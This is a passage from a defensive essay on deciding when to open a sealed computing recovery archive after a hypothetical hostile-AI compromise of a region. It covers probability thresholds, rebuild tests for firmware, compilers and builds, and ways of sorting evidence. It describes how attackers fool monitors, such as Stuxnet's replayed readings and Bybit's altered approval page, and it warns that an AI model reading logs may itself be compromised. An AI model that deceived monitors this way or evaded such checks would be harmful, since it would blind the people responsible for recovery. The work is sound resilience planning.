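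The argument fits archives because nobody can take back what an attacker learns from an opening. But Fisher points out that the option to wait has value only if the decision maker learns something by waiting. So a rule that makes custodians wait fourteen days should list the tests they will run in that time. If there are none, the delay sets back the region's rebuilding with no benefit.

Keeping the archives shut can have irreversible effects too. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes the same problem in climate policy. Money that a power company spends on cleaner equipment can't be recovered even if warming turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time and damage to ecosystems can be permanent, which is a reason to act early. Pindyck cites work by Charles Kolstad showing that when part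 of a policy's cost can't be recovered, uncertainty can favour either more or less action at the start. Pommeret and Prieur, in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, also find that the two kinds of irreversibility have opposite effects.

While custodians wait, a waterworks may break down beyond repair, or the last engineer who can start a bare machine may leave the region. These losses are their equivalent of permanent climate damage, so irreversibility alone is no reason to keep an archive shut. Custodians must identify which losses they could still repair next week and count the others in E, M or the harm from delay.

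### Where the starting probability comes from

No AI attack has yet left a region unable to build a computer it can trust, so there is no record of how often this happens. A custodian who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 is guessing, and two honest custodians with different guesses could reach opposite decisions about the same alarm. After the alarm described above, the probability of a real compromise is about 1% if the starting chance was 1 in 10,000, 9% if it was 1 in 1,000, and 50% if it was 1 in 100.

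One reply is to use a range, because custodians often need to know only whether the starting chance is above or below a threshold. In this example the threshold is 1 in 892, the starting chance at which one alarm brings the probability to 10%. Custodians can also split the guess into steps. If they put the chance of a serious break-in at 1 in 5, the chance that it then spreads through the region at 1 in 20, and the chance that no trustworthy machine survives at 1 in 10, the combined chance is 1 in 1,000. The July break-in at Hugging Face is evidence about the first step, but not much about the other two.

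If the range falls on both sides of the line, more evidence may settle the matter. Together with the first alarm, a second that is equally reliable and fully independent would raise a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 to about 50%, but would raise 1 in a million to only 1%. If an attacker triggered both alarms together, the second adds little evidence.

Custodians also need a way to combine their estimates. Suppose four of them put the probability at 2%, 4%, 5% and 30%. The ordinary average is just over 10%, so they would open the archive. The geometric mean (the fourth root of the four figures multiplied together) is about 6%, so they would keep it shut. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) finds that the wrong method causes a loss only when it leads to a different action than the true probability would. In one of its cases, averaging led to a loss of 0.182 when the lowest achievable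 was 0.165. The difference is modest, but custodians should choose a method before they know whose side it favours.

A different reply is to agree on the threshold in advance. Satellite operators do this when they decide whether to avoid a possible collision. According to *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (2025), current practice is to compare the estimated probability with a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000. But operators can also use geometry to estimate the starting chance of a collision, which is often around 1 in a million. Custodians can agree on a limit, but they have no similar way to calculate a starting chance.

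Even so, doctors' experience suggests that agreeing on E and M early would help. De Rooij and colleagues report that calculations from the harms of tuberculosis and its treatment usually give a treatment threshold of 2% to 3%, while most doctors say they would not treat a patient whose probability of having the disease is below 20% to 50%. In a study of 28 health workers in Rwanda, the calculated threshold rose from 2.8% to 11.9% when cost and regret were included, but the threshold the workers gave by intuition was 52.5%. De Rooij and colleagues found that clinicians gave more weight to a death from unjustified treatment than to one from untreated disease, which may be one reason for the gap.

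Custodians may likewise feel worse about a disaster they cause by opening than about one they allow by staying shut. If they think this difference should count, they can include it in E before an emergency, when others can question it. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* tries out a way for clinicians to set thresholds by weighing harms intuitively, and custodians could try something similar.

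Finally, a rule could use words such as "beyond reasonable doubt" instead of numbers. Words are easier to agree on, partly because people can interpret them differently. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2019) cites many studies in which both lawyers and laypeople understood the phrase very differently. Courts mostly refuse to define it, but they do quote the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who said it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the probability of guilt needed to convict is 10/11, or about 91%.

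A legal phrase therefore implies a judgment about how harmful each kind of mistake is, and that judgment may be wrong for an archive. In the example, a missed opening is nine times as bad as an unneeded one, so the threshold is 10%. Custodians who waited for 91% would still keep the archive shut at 80%, when the expected harm is 72 from staying shut and 2 from opening. Gruetzemacher asks for "extremely high-confidence verification" before the most drastic shutdowns, but gives no number and warns that it may not come quickly. That standard may be reasonable for cutting off power to billions of people, but an archive rule should not borrow the wording without comparing the harm from opening unnecessarily with the harm from staying shut.

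Combining a range of starting chances with a threshold agreed in advance is probably the most workable answer. If the custodians want their rule to work for any starting chance down to 1 in 10,000, they can require evidence that is at least 1,111 times as likely if the compromise is real as if it is not. One alarm of the kind described above, at 99 times as likely, would fall well short, but two independent ones would be more than enough. The drawback is that if the starting chance was really 1 in 100, the custodians would keep the archive shut until the probability of a real compromise reached 92%.

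## Signs that trustworthy computers cannot be rebuilt from what survives

Besides a threshold for how sure they must be, custodians need a sign to look for. The best trigger would be failure to rebuild, meaning that competent engineers have tried to make a trustworthy computer from surviving parts and files and could not. This is better than proof that a hostile AI has broken in, because most break-ins leave plenty of sound equipment behind. Hugging Face, for example, could rebuild from what it still had after the July 2026 break-in.

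An inability to rebuild trustworthy computers is a stricter test than evidence of a break-in, since few intrusions would cause it. It also tells custodians more about whether the archive is needed, because a region that can make its own clean computers has little use for one, however bad the break-in was. The test can work even if nobody detects the intruder. A skilled attacker may leave no trace in any log, but if it has tampered with a program, engineers who build that program in separate ways should get results that differ from the installed copy.

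The main drawback of testing this by attempting a rebuild is the time it takes. Proof of an intrusion might arrive in an afternoon, while an attempt to rebuild takes days, and the delay harms the region. Engineers can also fail for reasons unrelated to an attack, so they need to know beforehand which failures count as evidence.

The test starts with chips and firmware and works upwards, because a flaw in a lower layer can compromise everything above it. The region needs only one computer that passes at every layer, since engineers can use it to prepare others. If five computers survive and each independently has an 80% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is clean is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, but engineers can rely on a clean computer only if they can identify it.

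### Chips and firmware

One sign is firmware that differs from a record made before the attack. To check for this, engineers should clip a separate reader onto the memory chip and compare the fingerprint of its contents with the record. The comparison is reliable only if the reader itself is sound. Engineers should not rely on a copy produced by the computer itself, because compromised firmware can output a clean copy while the bad one keeps running.

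Attackers have hidden in firmware for years. In 2015 the security company Kaspersky described a group that could rewrite the firmware of hard disks from more than a dozen brands. Its implant survived reformatting the disk and reinstalling the operating system. Most disks had a command for writing firmware but none for reading it back, so owners had almost no way to find the implant. In 2018 another security company, ESET, reported an implant called LoJax in the chip that holds a motherboard's start-up firmware. Replacing the hard disk did not remove it. The Cisco and Barracuda cases described earlier show that network equipment has similar problems.

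A mismatch between a chip's contents and the record rules out the machine until somebody rewrites the chip from a clean copy. It does not prove an attack, because the owner may have installed an ordinary update after the record was made. The chip often also holds settings and a serial number, so engineers should compare only the parts that ought to stay the same.

A match clears only one chip, and a computer has many others with their own firmware. Nobody can inspect every transistor in a modern processor. Using processors made before capable AI existed reduces the risk, but even an old processor can be changed. Arbaugh, Keromytis and colleagues noted in a late-1990s paper on secure start-up that Intel's Pentium Pro and Pentium II could take new microcode (the processor's internal instructions) each time they started. The start-up firmware supplies that microcode, so engineers must check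 the firmware of old machines too.

### Boot code and the AEGIS design

Boot code is the series of programs that run between switching a computer on and starting its operating system. The sign of trouble is that one of these programs fails a check of its fingerprint or digital signature. *Automated Recovery in a Secure Bootstrap Process*, by Arbaugh, Keromytis and colleagues, describes AEGIS, an early design that makes these checks and repairs what fails them. A small piece of trusted code runs first. It checks the next program and hands over control only if the signature is valid, and the checking continues in this way up to the operating system.

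When a check fails, AEGIS fetches a clean replacement from a trusted repository and restarts the computer. Carrying on with a warning could let malicious code run, and halting could let an attacker disable the computer by damaging a single file. The repository can be a server on the network or a read-only memory card inside the machine. The card is much like a recovery archive for one computer. If the repository is unavailable after several attempts, the machine follows a default set by its owner and either runs in a limited way or halts.

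Arbaugh and colleagues state three assumptions:

- The attacker has not compromised the motherboard, the processor or the trusted part of the start-up firmware.
- There is a working system of certificates that link each signing key to its owner.
- A trusted repository exists.

After an AI attack, firmware implants could break AEGIS's first assumption and stolen keys could undermine the second. A recovery archive can satisfy the third, but custodians should not open it automatically, as AEGIS does with its repository. A file can be copied from a memory card without loss, but opening an archive can expose its contents and its custodians.

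An ordinary fault can also look like an attack. AEGIS treats both an expired certificate and tampering as failures. A computer whose clock has reset after a long power cut may reject valid certificates, so engineers should set the date by hand and try again before counting the failure as a sign of an attack. A successful check shows that somebody with the right key approved the code, but the code could still be harmful.

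### Compilers

Engineers can trust a compiler if people have checked its source code and the working program matches that source. Reading the source alone is not enough, because of the attack that Thompson described in 1984. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had raised a similar idea ten years earlier, in a security review of the Multics operating system. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it translates the login program, it adds a secret password.
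2. The attacker makes a second change, so that the compiler also recognises its own source and inserts both changes whenever it translates that.
3. The attacker compiles this source, installs the result as the working compiler, and then deletes both changes from the source.

The source now looks clean, but anyone who recompiles it with the installed compiler gets another tampered one.

David Wheeler's remedy, diverse double-compiling, checks the suspect compiler, A, using an unrelated compiler, B. Engineers first use B to translate A's source. The result does the same job as an honest A, but its machine code is different because B translates in its own way. Engineers then use this new compiler to translate A's source again. If A is honest and originally compiled itself, the second result should match A byte for byte. If A contains Thompson's trick, the two will differ.

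Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), proves that the method works under stated assumptions and applies it to four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used, and a small compiler containing a deliberate Thompson-style attack. B does not have to be trustworthy in general, as long as it contains no trick aimed at A. A compiler from another maker and an earlier period is therefore a good choice, preferably on a disc that has been in a cupboard for years. If B comes from a server that the attacker could reach, both compilers may contain the same tampering, and a match would prove little. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a compiler that writes the current date into its output.

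Engineers can also do without a finished compiler. In a process called bootstrapping, they start with a program small enough to check by hand, use it to build a slightly more capable one, and continue until they reach a modern compiler. In 2018 Guix, a Linux-based operating system, still started from about 250 MB of ready-made programs, which *Reduced Binary Seed Bootstrap* (janneke, 2018) described as next to impossible to inspect. Five years later, Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced that more than 22,000 packages now traced back to a program of 357 bytes.

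That program, hex0, turns pairs of typed digits into bytes. Its source lists its own bytes as digits, with comments added, so a person with a printout can check all 357 bytes. Guix still needed a 25 MiB helper program and a running Linux kernel for the first builds. Another project has since removed the need for an existing kernel by starting with a tiny one written in hex0's notation.

*A C++ toolchain from 357 bytes, in Bazel* (Zakaria, August 2026) describes building a current C++ compiler from the same starting program. The compiler then built a widely used code library, which passed all 236 tests. An automatic audit found that the build ran only two outside programs, the 357-byte starting program and the host computer's command shell. Zakaria used a large language model to finish the work, which is a drawback in a tool for recovering from a hostile AI. People can read and check every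 step, but they would have to do so before the attack.

Compilers are therefore probably the layer engineers have the best chance of rebuilding. They would need the 357 bytes on paper, unaltered source code for the later steps, and a computer with sound firmware. A region that keeps these outside its archive should rarely have to open it because of compilers alone.

### Operating systems

An operating system has far more code than a team could read in an emergency, so engineers have to compare copies instead. They should worry if two teams build the same source and get different results, or if the two results match each other but not the installed copy. The comparison only works for reproducible builds, which always give the same output from the same source, compiler and settings. *They don't care about this* (2026) distinguishes builds that match byte for byte from builds that only behave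 the same way. The looser standard is risky after an attack, because a backdoor may not change a program's behaviour until somebody uses it.

Byte-for-byte matches are now normal for some software. In May 2026 Debian, one of the main versions of Linux, began to block new packages that it could not reproduce and updates that made existing packages unreproducible. Gevers (2026) announced the rule in *bits from the release team* and said in a later message that there would be some exceptions. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* puts the match rate at over 98%, though other reports apply that figure only to packages that do not depend on the type of processor.

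Rebuilds of other software match much less often. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (2026) looked at about 1,100 projects that use Docker, a system for packaging a program with everything it needs to run. Only 2.7% of the builds matched without adjustment, and almost 79% still differed after the researchers had dealt with common harmless causes. In *No Snake Oil* (2026), two tools rebuilt popular Python packages, and only 15% and 19% of the results were identical to the published versions. When a program set aside harmless differences, 60% and 79% of the rebuilds that used equivalent source were acceptable matches. After an attack, engineers would have to check that program too.

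The most useful figures for custodians come from *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026), which tested whether versions of Android apps that had once matched exactly when rebuilt would still do so. According to a summary by Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes the practice, 83% of the 18,904 versions tested could be built again, and 94% of those still matched. About 22% therefore failed one step or the other in ordinary conditions. A missing dependency, meaning other software that the build required, was the main cause in 76% of the cases where an app would not build.

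Missing files would be much more common after an AI attack because networks would be cut. Engineers should look for them on old discs and in university stores across the region before they count a rebuild as failed. If nobody has a necessary file, the region can't rebuild and the custodians may have to open the archive to get it, but the missing file is not evidence of tampering.

These figures also show why the test should use a small operating system. If the system has 50 packages and each has an independent 98% chance of matching, the chance that all 50 match is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so the test would usually fail even without an attacker. The engineers should choose packages that have matched in every drill, so that a new mismatch is a real warning. They may soon be able to extend the test to some firmware. In July 2026 Reproducible Builds announced a public page of rebuild checks that includes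 firmware images for OpenWrt, an open-source operating system for routers.

### Signing keys, and the factories that make replacements

A signing key is a secret number that a publisher uses to mark files as genuine. Anyone who steals it can sign any file with a signature that passes every mathematical check. Engineers should suspect theft if they find two different files with valid signatures for the same release, or if a publisher can't account for everyone who had access to the key. An old file that matches a fingerprint printed before the attack is still good even if somebody stole the key later, but a newer file signed with that key is not safe to use.

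Losing signing keys should not be enough reason to open an archive, because engineers with one trustworthy computer can generate new keys on it and hand them out in person. If they have no such computer, the failure is in one of the lower layers.

Factories matter in the longer term because a region that cleans its computers but can't replace them will run short as they wear out. Engineers can take finished circuit boards at random, read their firmware with separate equipment and compare it with the maker's records. They should also check the device that writes the firmware, since one compromised device can infect every board it programs. A clean sample is only partly reassuring because it can miss tampering. If an attacker has tampered with one board in 20, a random sample of 20 will include no tampered boards about 36% of the time, and a sample of 60 about 5% of the time.

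A factory may have stopped because it lacks power or parts, so a stoppage alone is not evidence of tampering. Most regions have never made their own chips, so their inability to make them now is not a sign of anything. A more useful measure is how many sound machines and spare parts a region has, and how long they would last without new supplies.

### How US banks decide to use their vaults

The banking industry already has a rule based on failure to recover. Sheltered Harbor, a US standard for protecting customers' account data, grew out of government exercises based on the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. The company took 27 days to restore basic operations after that attack. Every night, each participating institution places an encrypted copy of its account data in an offline vault.

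In Sheltered Harbor's *Norges Overview Deck* (2025), a bank first responds to an incident with its ordinary continuity and disaster-recovery plans, and turns to the vault when those plans are failing to meet their time targets. The American Bankers Association's *Sheltered Harbor* describes a stricter condition, in which all other options for restoring critical systems have failed. A time limit is better for an archive, because engineers can nearly always think of one more thing to try, and custodians who wait for every option to fail may wait far too long.

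The affected institution activates its own plan. ABA explains that each institution prepares its decision arrangements and a restoration platform in advance. The platform may belong to a service provider or another financial firm. According to InvestmentNews' *Wall Street aims to protect 401(k)s from hacking nightmare*, a partner could give customers access to their accounts within about 24 hours. The 2025 timeline also includes a warning before activation. Custodians could copy this by getting ready to travel when a rebuild test begins, instead of waiting for the result.

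Nobody had used a vault by late December 2022, according to *Thwarting Data Nightmares* (Martin, 2022), and there is no public record of any use since. The scheme's organisers expected most ransomware attacks to be manageable without it, according to *Sheltered Harbor* (Lawrence, 2021). The scheme is a good example of how to write a trigger, but there is no evidence of whether a bank would follow one under pressure.

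The comparison with an AI attack is also limited. The banks' vaults contain data but no executable code, and the rule assumes that a partner still has working computers. A recovery archive is for emergencies in which the partner's computers may be compromised too. A bank also loses little by using its vault unnecessarily, because it makes a new copy the next night.

After about ten years, Sheltered Harbor's board decided to close the organisation and transfer its main assets to its parent, FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information about threats. FS-ISAC's *Sheltered Harbor Announces Planned Wind-Down* says that all FS-ISAC members will have access to the specification, which a group of senior executives called the Resilience Congress will manage. Previously, only participants and auditors could see it in full. The notice does not mention the independent audits and yearly recertification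 that participants used to need, so it is unclear whether anyone will still check that the vaults work. An archive may have to outlast the organisation that built it, so the rule for opening it should name a successor and whoever will take over the inspections.

### A sample trigger

For the ten-site example, custodians could write the trigger like this. The figures are illustrative.

Three teams will each try to build the reference system from surviving equipment and files. The teams may not share staff, computers or network connections. Their computers must come from three different makers, and at least one team must use machines made before 2015. If no two teams have produced matching clean builds ten days after the start, the custodians may vote on opening the archive.

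The reference system is the small operating system that the teams practise with in drills. It should differ from the one in the archive, so that an attacker who watches the test doesn't learn what the archive contains. The teams also need the reference system's fingerprints and the firmware records on paper, stored outside the archive, so that the custodians can decide whether to open the archive without opening it first.

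Two teams pass if they meet all of these conditions:

- Their compilers, kernels and basic tools are identical byte for byte, and match the fingerprints from the last successful drill.
- The firmware on both teams' computers matches the records from before the attack, according to a separate reader.
- Each finished system can build itself again from source and get the same result.
- The region has enough sound parts to prepare 20 more computers in the same way within 30 days.

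If two teams pass and the third gets a different result, the region has passed, and engineers should find out what went wrong with the third. If all three builds match one another but not the paper record, the region has not passed, because the same tampering may have reached every team. If a team can't start for lack of people or electricity, the custodians should find a replacement rather than count it as a failure, since the test has produced no evidence yet.

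A pass means the region can rebuild, but its neighbours may still want proof before they connect to the new computers. US financial firms treat providing this proof as a separate job. The *Reconnection Framework* (2025) from SIFMA, a securities industry association, has five steps (assess, remediate, assure, reconnect and recover), so a firm must reassure its partners before it reconnects.

How much a failed test proves depends on how often good teams fail without an attack. Suppose each team has a 20% chance of failing for ordinary reasons, independently of the others, and any two teams that succeed will match. At least two of the three then fail about 10% of the time. Even if a compromise always made the test fail, a failed test would be less than ten times as likely with a compromise as without one, far short of the 1,111 times the earlier example required. If practice reduced each team's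 chance of failing to 1%, at least two would fail about 0.03% of the time, and a failed test would be more than 3,000 times as likely with a compromise as without one.

A team would need about 300 attempts without a failure to be reasonably confident that the rate was as low as 1%, and no team will hold that many drills. Failures are also less independent in an emergency, because one power cut or epidemic can affect all three teams. The custodians should therefore treat 3,000 as an upper limit and, before counting any failure, ask the team to repeat it in front of an engineer from another team.

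## Gathering evidence when the instruments may be compromised

After an AI attack, most of the tools custodians would use to judge whether they need the archive depend on computers the attacker may control. Logs sit on servers, scanners get their updates over the network, and telephone exchanges run on software. An AI model that custodians use to read the logs may be running on a compromised machine, or may be a copy of the attacker. Hugging Face was able to use an AI model on its own equipment in July 2026, but after a wider attack nobody could assume that such equipment was uncompromised.

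Custodians need trustworthy computers to find out whether they have any. The rebuild test partly avoids this circularity because it relies on paper records and separate chip readers, but custodians still have to decide when to start the test and whether to believe the result.

### Stuxnet's false readings

Stuxnet was malicious software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) explains that it changed the code on industrial controllers, the small computers that run valves and motors, and hid the changes from the operators. One early version closed the valves that feed gas into the centrifuges. Symantec, the security company that analyzed it, found that it recorded the plant's normal readings and then replayed them during the attack.

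According to Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the recording lasted 21 seconds and ran in a loop. It deceived both the alarm software and the people in the control room, because both relied on readings from the same controller. A second operator at another screen would have seen the same false values.

But Langner found that the recording used for the deception slowed the controller so much that the attackers had to switch off the alarm for slow running. An external timer wired to the controller might have detected the slowdown.

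Broken centrifuges were also harder to hide than false readings. Later versions of Stuxnet changed the motor speeds, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* notes that more centrifuges broke than expected. But this centrifuge model often broke anyway, so the institute could say only that Stuxnet might be the cause. A count of broken machines can show that something is wrong when every screen looks normal, but it may not identify the cause.

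### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. At least three people had to approve any transfer from the wallet that held it. NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* explains that the approvers saw what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the request they approved gave the attackers control of the wallet. The attackers had altered the web page that all the approvers used to check the request, so three approvals gave little more protection than one.

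The page belonged to another company, Safe. DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* reports that the security firm Sygnia found no compromise of Bybit's own systems. A custodian with a clean computer could be deceived in the same way by a page from elsewhere. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the altered code acted only on Bybit's wallets, so Safe's other customers had nothing unusual to report. So if one region suspects an attack, normal screens in a neighboring region are only weak evidence against one.

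Somebody removed the malicious code from Safe's site two minutes after the Bybit theft. Investigators still found it in copies of the page saved by the Chrome browser, according to Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*. Custodians should therefore have engineers unplug a few affected machines at the start of an emergency, before anyone cleans or reinstalls them, and keep them as they are.

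### A procedure for sorting the evidence

Custodians can reduce the risk of being deceived by one compromised source if they sort their evidence in four steps:

1. List what each piece of evidence depends on, from the sensor to the person who reports it.
2. Where several items depend on the same thing, and an attacker or an accident could have affected it, keep the best item and strike out the others.
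3. Add out-of-band evidence, from outside the suspect systems.
4. Have separate teams write down their findings before they confer.

At one of the ten sites, the list might look like this (the entries are illustrative):

| Evidence | Depends on | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm from an intrusion scanner | Regional network, scanner and its updates | Keep |
| AI summary of server logs | Regional network, log servers, AI model and the machine it runs on | Strike out |
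| Emailed report from the power company | Regional network, mail server, company's control system | Strike out |
| Firmware compared using a clip-on reader | Reader, paper record, engineer | Keep |
| Water pressure on a mechanical gauge | Gauge, person who reads it | Keep |

The first three items all use the regional network. Of these, the custodians keep only the alarm, because it depends on the fewest other things. The two they strike out may still help engineers decide where to look.

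Indirect shared dependencies are the easiest to miss. Two scanners from different makers may use the same list of known attacks, and two teams may have received their instructions in the same email. Engineers should identify most shared dependencies before an emergency, when they can ask suppliers what their products rely on.

Out-of-band evidence comes in several kinds, each with its own weakness:

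- Physical measurements come from instruments such as dial gauges, thermometers and electricity meters with a turning disc. If the dial and the screen disagree, the screen is probably wrong, although dials break too.
- Paper records show what was normal before the attack. A page printed during the emergency is only the computer's own account in another form.
- Old isolated machines can read discs and calculate fingerprints. Every disc that somebody inserts could carry something harmful, so each machine should have one job.
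- Human witnesses can describe what they saw for themselves. An engineer who saw a closed valve is out-of-band evidence, but one who saw a screen that showed a closed valve is not. They should report in person, because AI can imitate a voice or a face on a video call.

All of this evidence can be accurate and still mislead. An attacker that controls a pump can burst a real pipe in front of witnesses to help stage a false alarm. A burst pipe is also very weak evidence of whether engineers can still build a clean computer.

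The teams write their reports separately so that they don't influence one another. If the first team announces that it has found tampering, the second may search until it finds some too, or keep quiet about a clean result. Each report should say what the team saw, what equipment it used and how often it would expect to see the same thing without an attack. The custodians then open the reports together and let the teams discuss them, since discussion can uncover simple mistakes such as a clock set to the wrong date. They should keep the original reports so that nobody can later mistake a revised conclusion for an independent finding.

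### Why five reports can count as one

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the chance of seeing it if the compromise is real, divided by the chance of seeing it if not. The alarm in the earlier example has a ratio of 99, because it has a 99% chance of sounding if there is a compromise and a 1% chance if there isn't. When pieces of evidence are independent, their ratios multiply, so five such alarms would have a combined ratio of 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion. That would raise a starting chance of 1 in 1,000 to near-certainty.

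But suppose the five alarms come from sensors on one network. There is a 5% chance that a fault or an intruder in the network makes all five sound, whether or not the region's computers are beyond rebuilding. The rest of the time they work independently, as before. The chance that all five sound is then

- 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.99⁵ = 0.953 if the compromise is real, and
- 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01⁵ = 0.050 if it is not.

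The ratio is about 19. For a single sensor on the same network, the two chances are 0.9905 and 0.0595, a ratio of about 17, so the other four sensors add almost nothing. One alarm raises a starting chance of 1 in 1,000 to 1.6%, and all five raise it to 1.9%.

A hundred sensors would not help either. The chance that they all go off without a real compromise never falls below 5%, so the likelihood ratio can never exceed 1/0.05, or 20. The earlier rule for starting chances as low as 1 in 10,000 requires a ratio of 1,111. Three sensors on three fully independent networks would meet it, with a ratio of about 4,600.

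Reassuring reports have the same weakness, as operators at the plant Stuxnet attacked discovered. Suppose an attacker that has compromised the region has a 50% chance of making all five sensors read normal, and that without a compromise they would all read normal about 90% of the time. If the custodians initially put the probability of a compromise at 20%, five normal readings would lower it only to about 12%, still above the 10% threshold in the earlier example.

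The 5% and 50% are guesses, because maintenance records can show how often a network fails by accident but not how often a hostile AI would interfere with it. Custodians who can't agree on the chance of a shared false alarm can still work out how low it would have to be to justify their decision. Reaching 1,111 with one network would require that chance to be below 0.09%, and few engineers would vouch for that during an attack.

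### Reaching agreement when some people may lie

Custodians also have to combine reports from people, some of whom may be lying. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease studied this problem in 1982, using the example of Byzantine generals who surround a city and must agree by messenger on whether to attack. Some of the generals are traitors, who may tell different generals different things. If the messages are unsigned, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing despite f traitors only if there are at least 3f + 1 generals in total.

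Three people are therefore too few to cope with one liar. Suppose Ana tells Ben and Carla that her site failed the rebuild test, and Carla then tells Ben that Ana reported a pass. Ben would hear the same conflicting accounts if Ana had told Carla that the site passed and Carla had repeated this honestly, so he can't tell which of them is lying.

A fourth person, Dev, solves the problem. Ben now has three accounts: what Ana told him, and what Carla and Dev say she told them. If only Carla is lying, the other two accounts match and Ben goes with the majority. If only Ana is lying, Ben, Carla and Dev honestly pass on what she told them, so all three have the same accounts and reach the same conclusion.

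With more rounds of messages, seven custodians can cope with two liars, and ten sites that report to one another can cope with three. The proof assumes that messages arrive, that people notice when one is missing, and that they know who sent each one. A familiar voice on the telephone no longer establishes who is calling, because AI can imitate voices.

If participants sign their messages and nobody can forge the signatures, Carla cannot change Ana's report without Ben noticing, and the honest participants can agree no matter how many others lie. Meeting in one room also works, because Ana cannot tell Ben one thing and Carla another when both are listening.

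However, the result does not guarantee that what they agree on is true. If seven honest custodians all rely on one replayed reading, they will agree quickly and be wrong. Bybit's approvers also agreed, and the theft could succeed without a traitor among them. Custodians should therefore sort the evidence by what it depends on before they count how many people believe it.

### What hardware attestation proves

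Many computers contain a TPM (trusted platform module), a small security chip with its own secret key. As the computer starts, each program gives the chip a fingerprint of the next one before running it. The chip combines the fingerprints into a record that software can add to but cannot rewrite until the computer restarts. In hardware attestation, a checker sends the computer a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the record. The checker compares the record with the one that known-good software would produce. Attestation only reports what ran, whereas AEGIS, the start-up design described earlier, does not run a program that fails a check.

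The random number prevents the computer from replaying an old answer, as Stuxnet did with its readings. A valid answer proves that somebody with the chip's key signed that record after receiving the number. To conclude that the computer is sound, the checker must also trust that

- the chip's maker did not keep or leak the key, and nobody has extracted it since,
- the first program to run was honest, because nothing measured it,
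- the answer came from this computer, which could have passed the question to a clean one elsewhere,
- nobody has taken over the genuine programs since they started, and
- nobody can forge the signature.

Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, estimates that extracting a key from a TPM costs no more than a few tens of thousands of dollars. Garrett adds that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256 signatures, and P-256 may now be weak. A correct record is therefore only modest evidence in a computer's favour, though a wrong one is a good reason to reject it. Engineers should still read the computer's firmware with a separate device, even though that is slower.

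### Signatures and hashes after the discoveries of 2026

Engineers can check a file by its digital signature or by comparing its hash, a kind of fingerprint, with the one on an archive's printed list. AI systems found several new attacks on cryptography in 2026, and custodians need to know which of them affect these checks.

A hostile AI may know of cryptographic attacks that nobody has published, since finding one can take little time and money. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found an attack on the signature scheme HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. NIST, the US standards agency, was considering HAWK as a defense against future quantum computers, and the scheme had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the attack halves the effective key size. For the smallest version, it cuts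 the work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the attack does not work on other schemes.

RSA, an older and very common encryption scheme, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to make a much larger number. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, used Claude to find them for an 896-bit challenge number and printed both primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them. The job took ten days on many graphics processors, or about 30 years of processor time in total, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. The previous record, for an 862-bit number, had been set only 16 days earlier.

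Claude adapted existing software for this and did not find a fundamentally faster method, so longer keys remain much harder to break. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that an 862-bit key has about 74 bits of security, so breaking it takes roughly 2⁷⁴ steps. The usual estimate for a 2,048-bit key is 112 bits, or about 275 billion (2³⁸) times as much work. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, concludes that ordinary computers still cannot break 2,048-bit keys.

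Forging an RSA signature can be easier than finding the key. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes a method that is practical against 1,024-bit keys and lowers the estimated security of longer ones in some uses. Kovacs's *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (2026) reports that the agents made such forgeries easier in November, though 2,048-bit keys remain secure. This matters to engineers searching old discs for missing files, because software from the 2000s may carry 1,024-bit signatures.

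The most serious discovery is still partly secret. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that on 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected schemes, but said that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected and that there is no immediate threat to the public.

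Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. These include P-256 and Ed25519, which many publishers use to sign software. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred the same alternatives. Browser makers' behaviour favours Valsorda's reading. Garrett points out that Chrome will soon stop trusting P-256 in certificates used to issue other certificates, but will still accept 2,048-bit RSA there.

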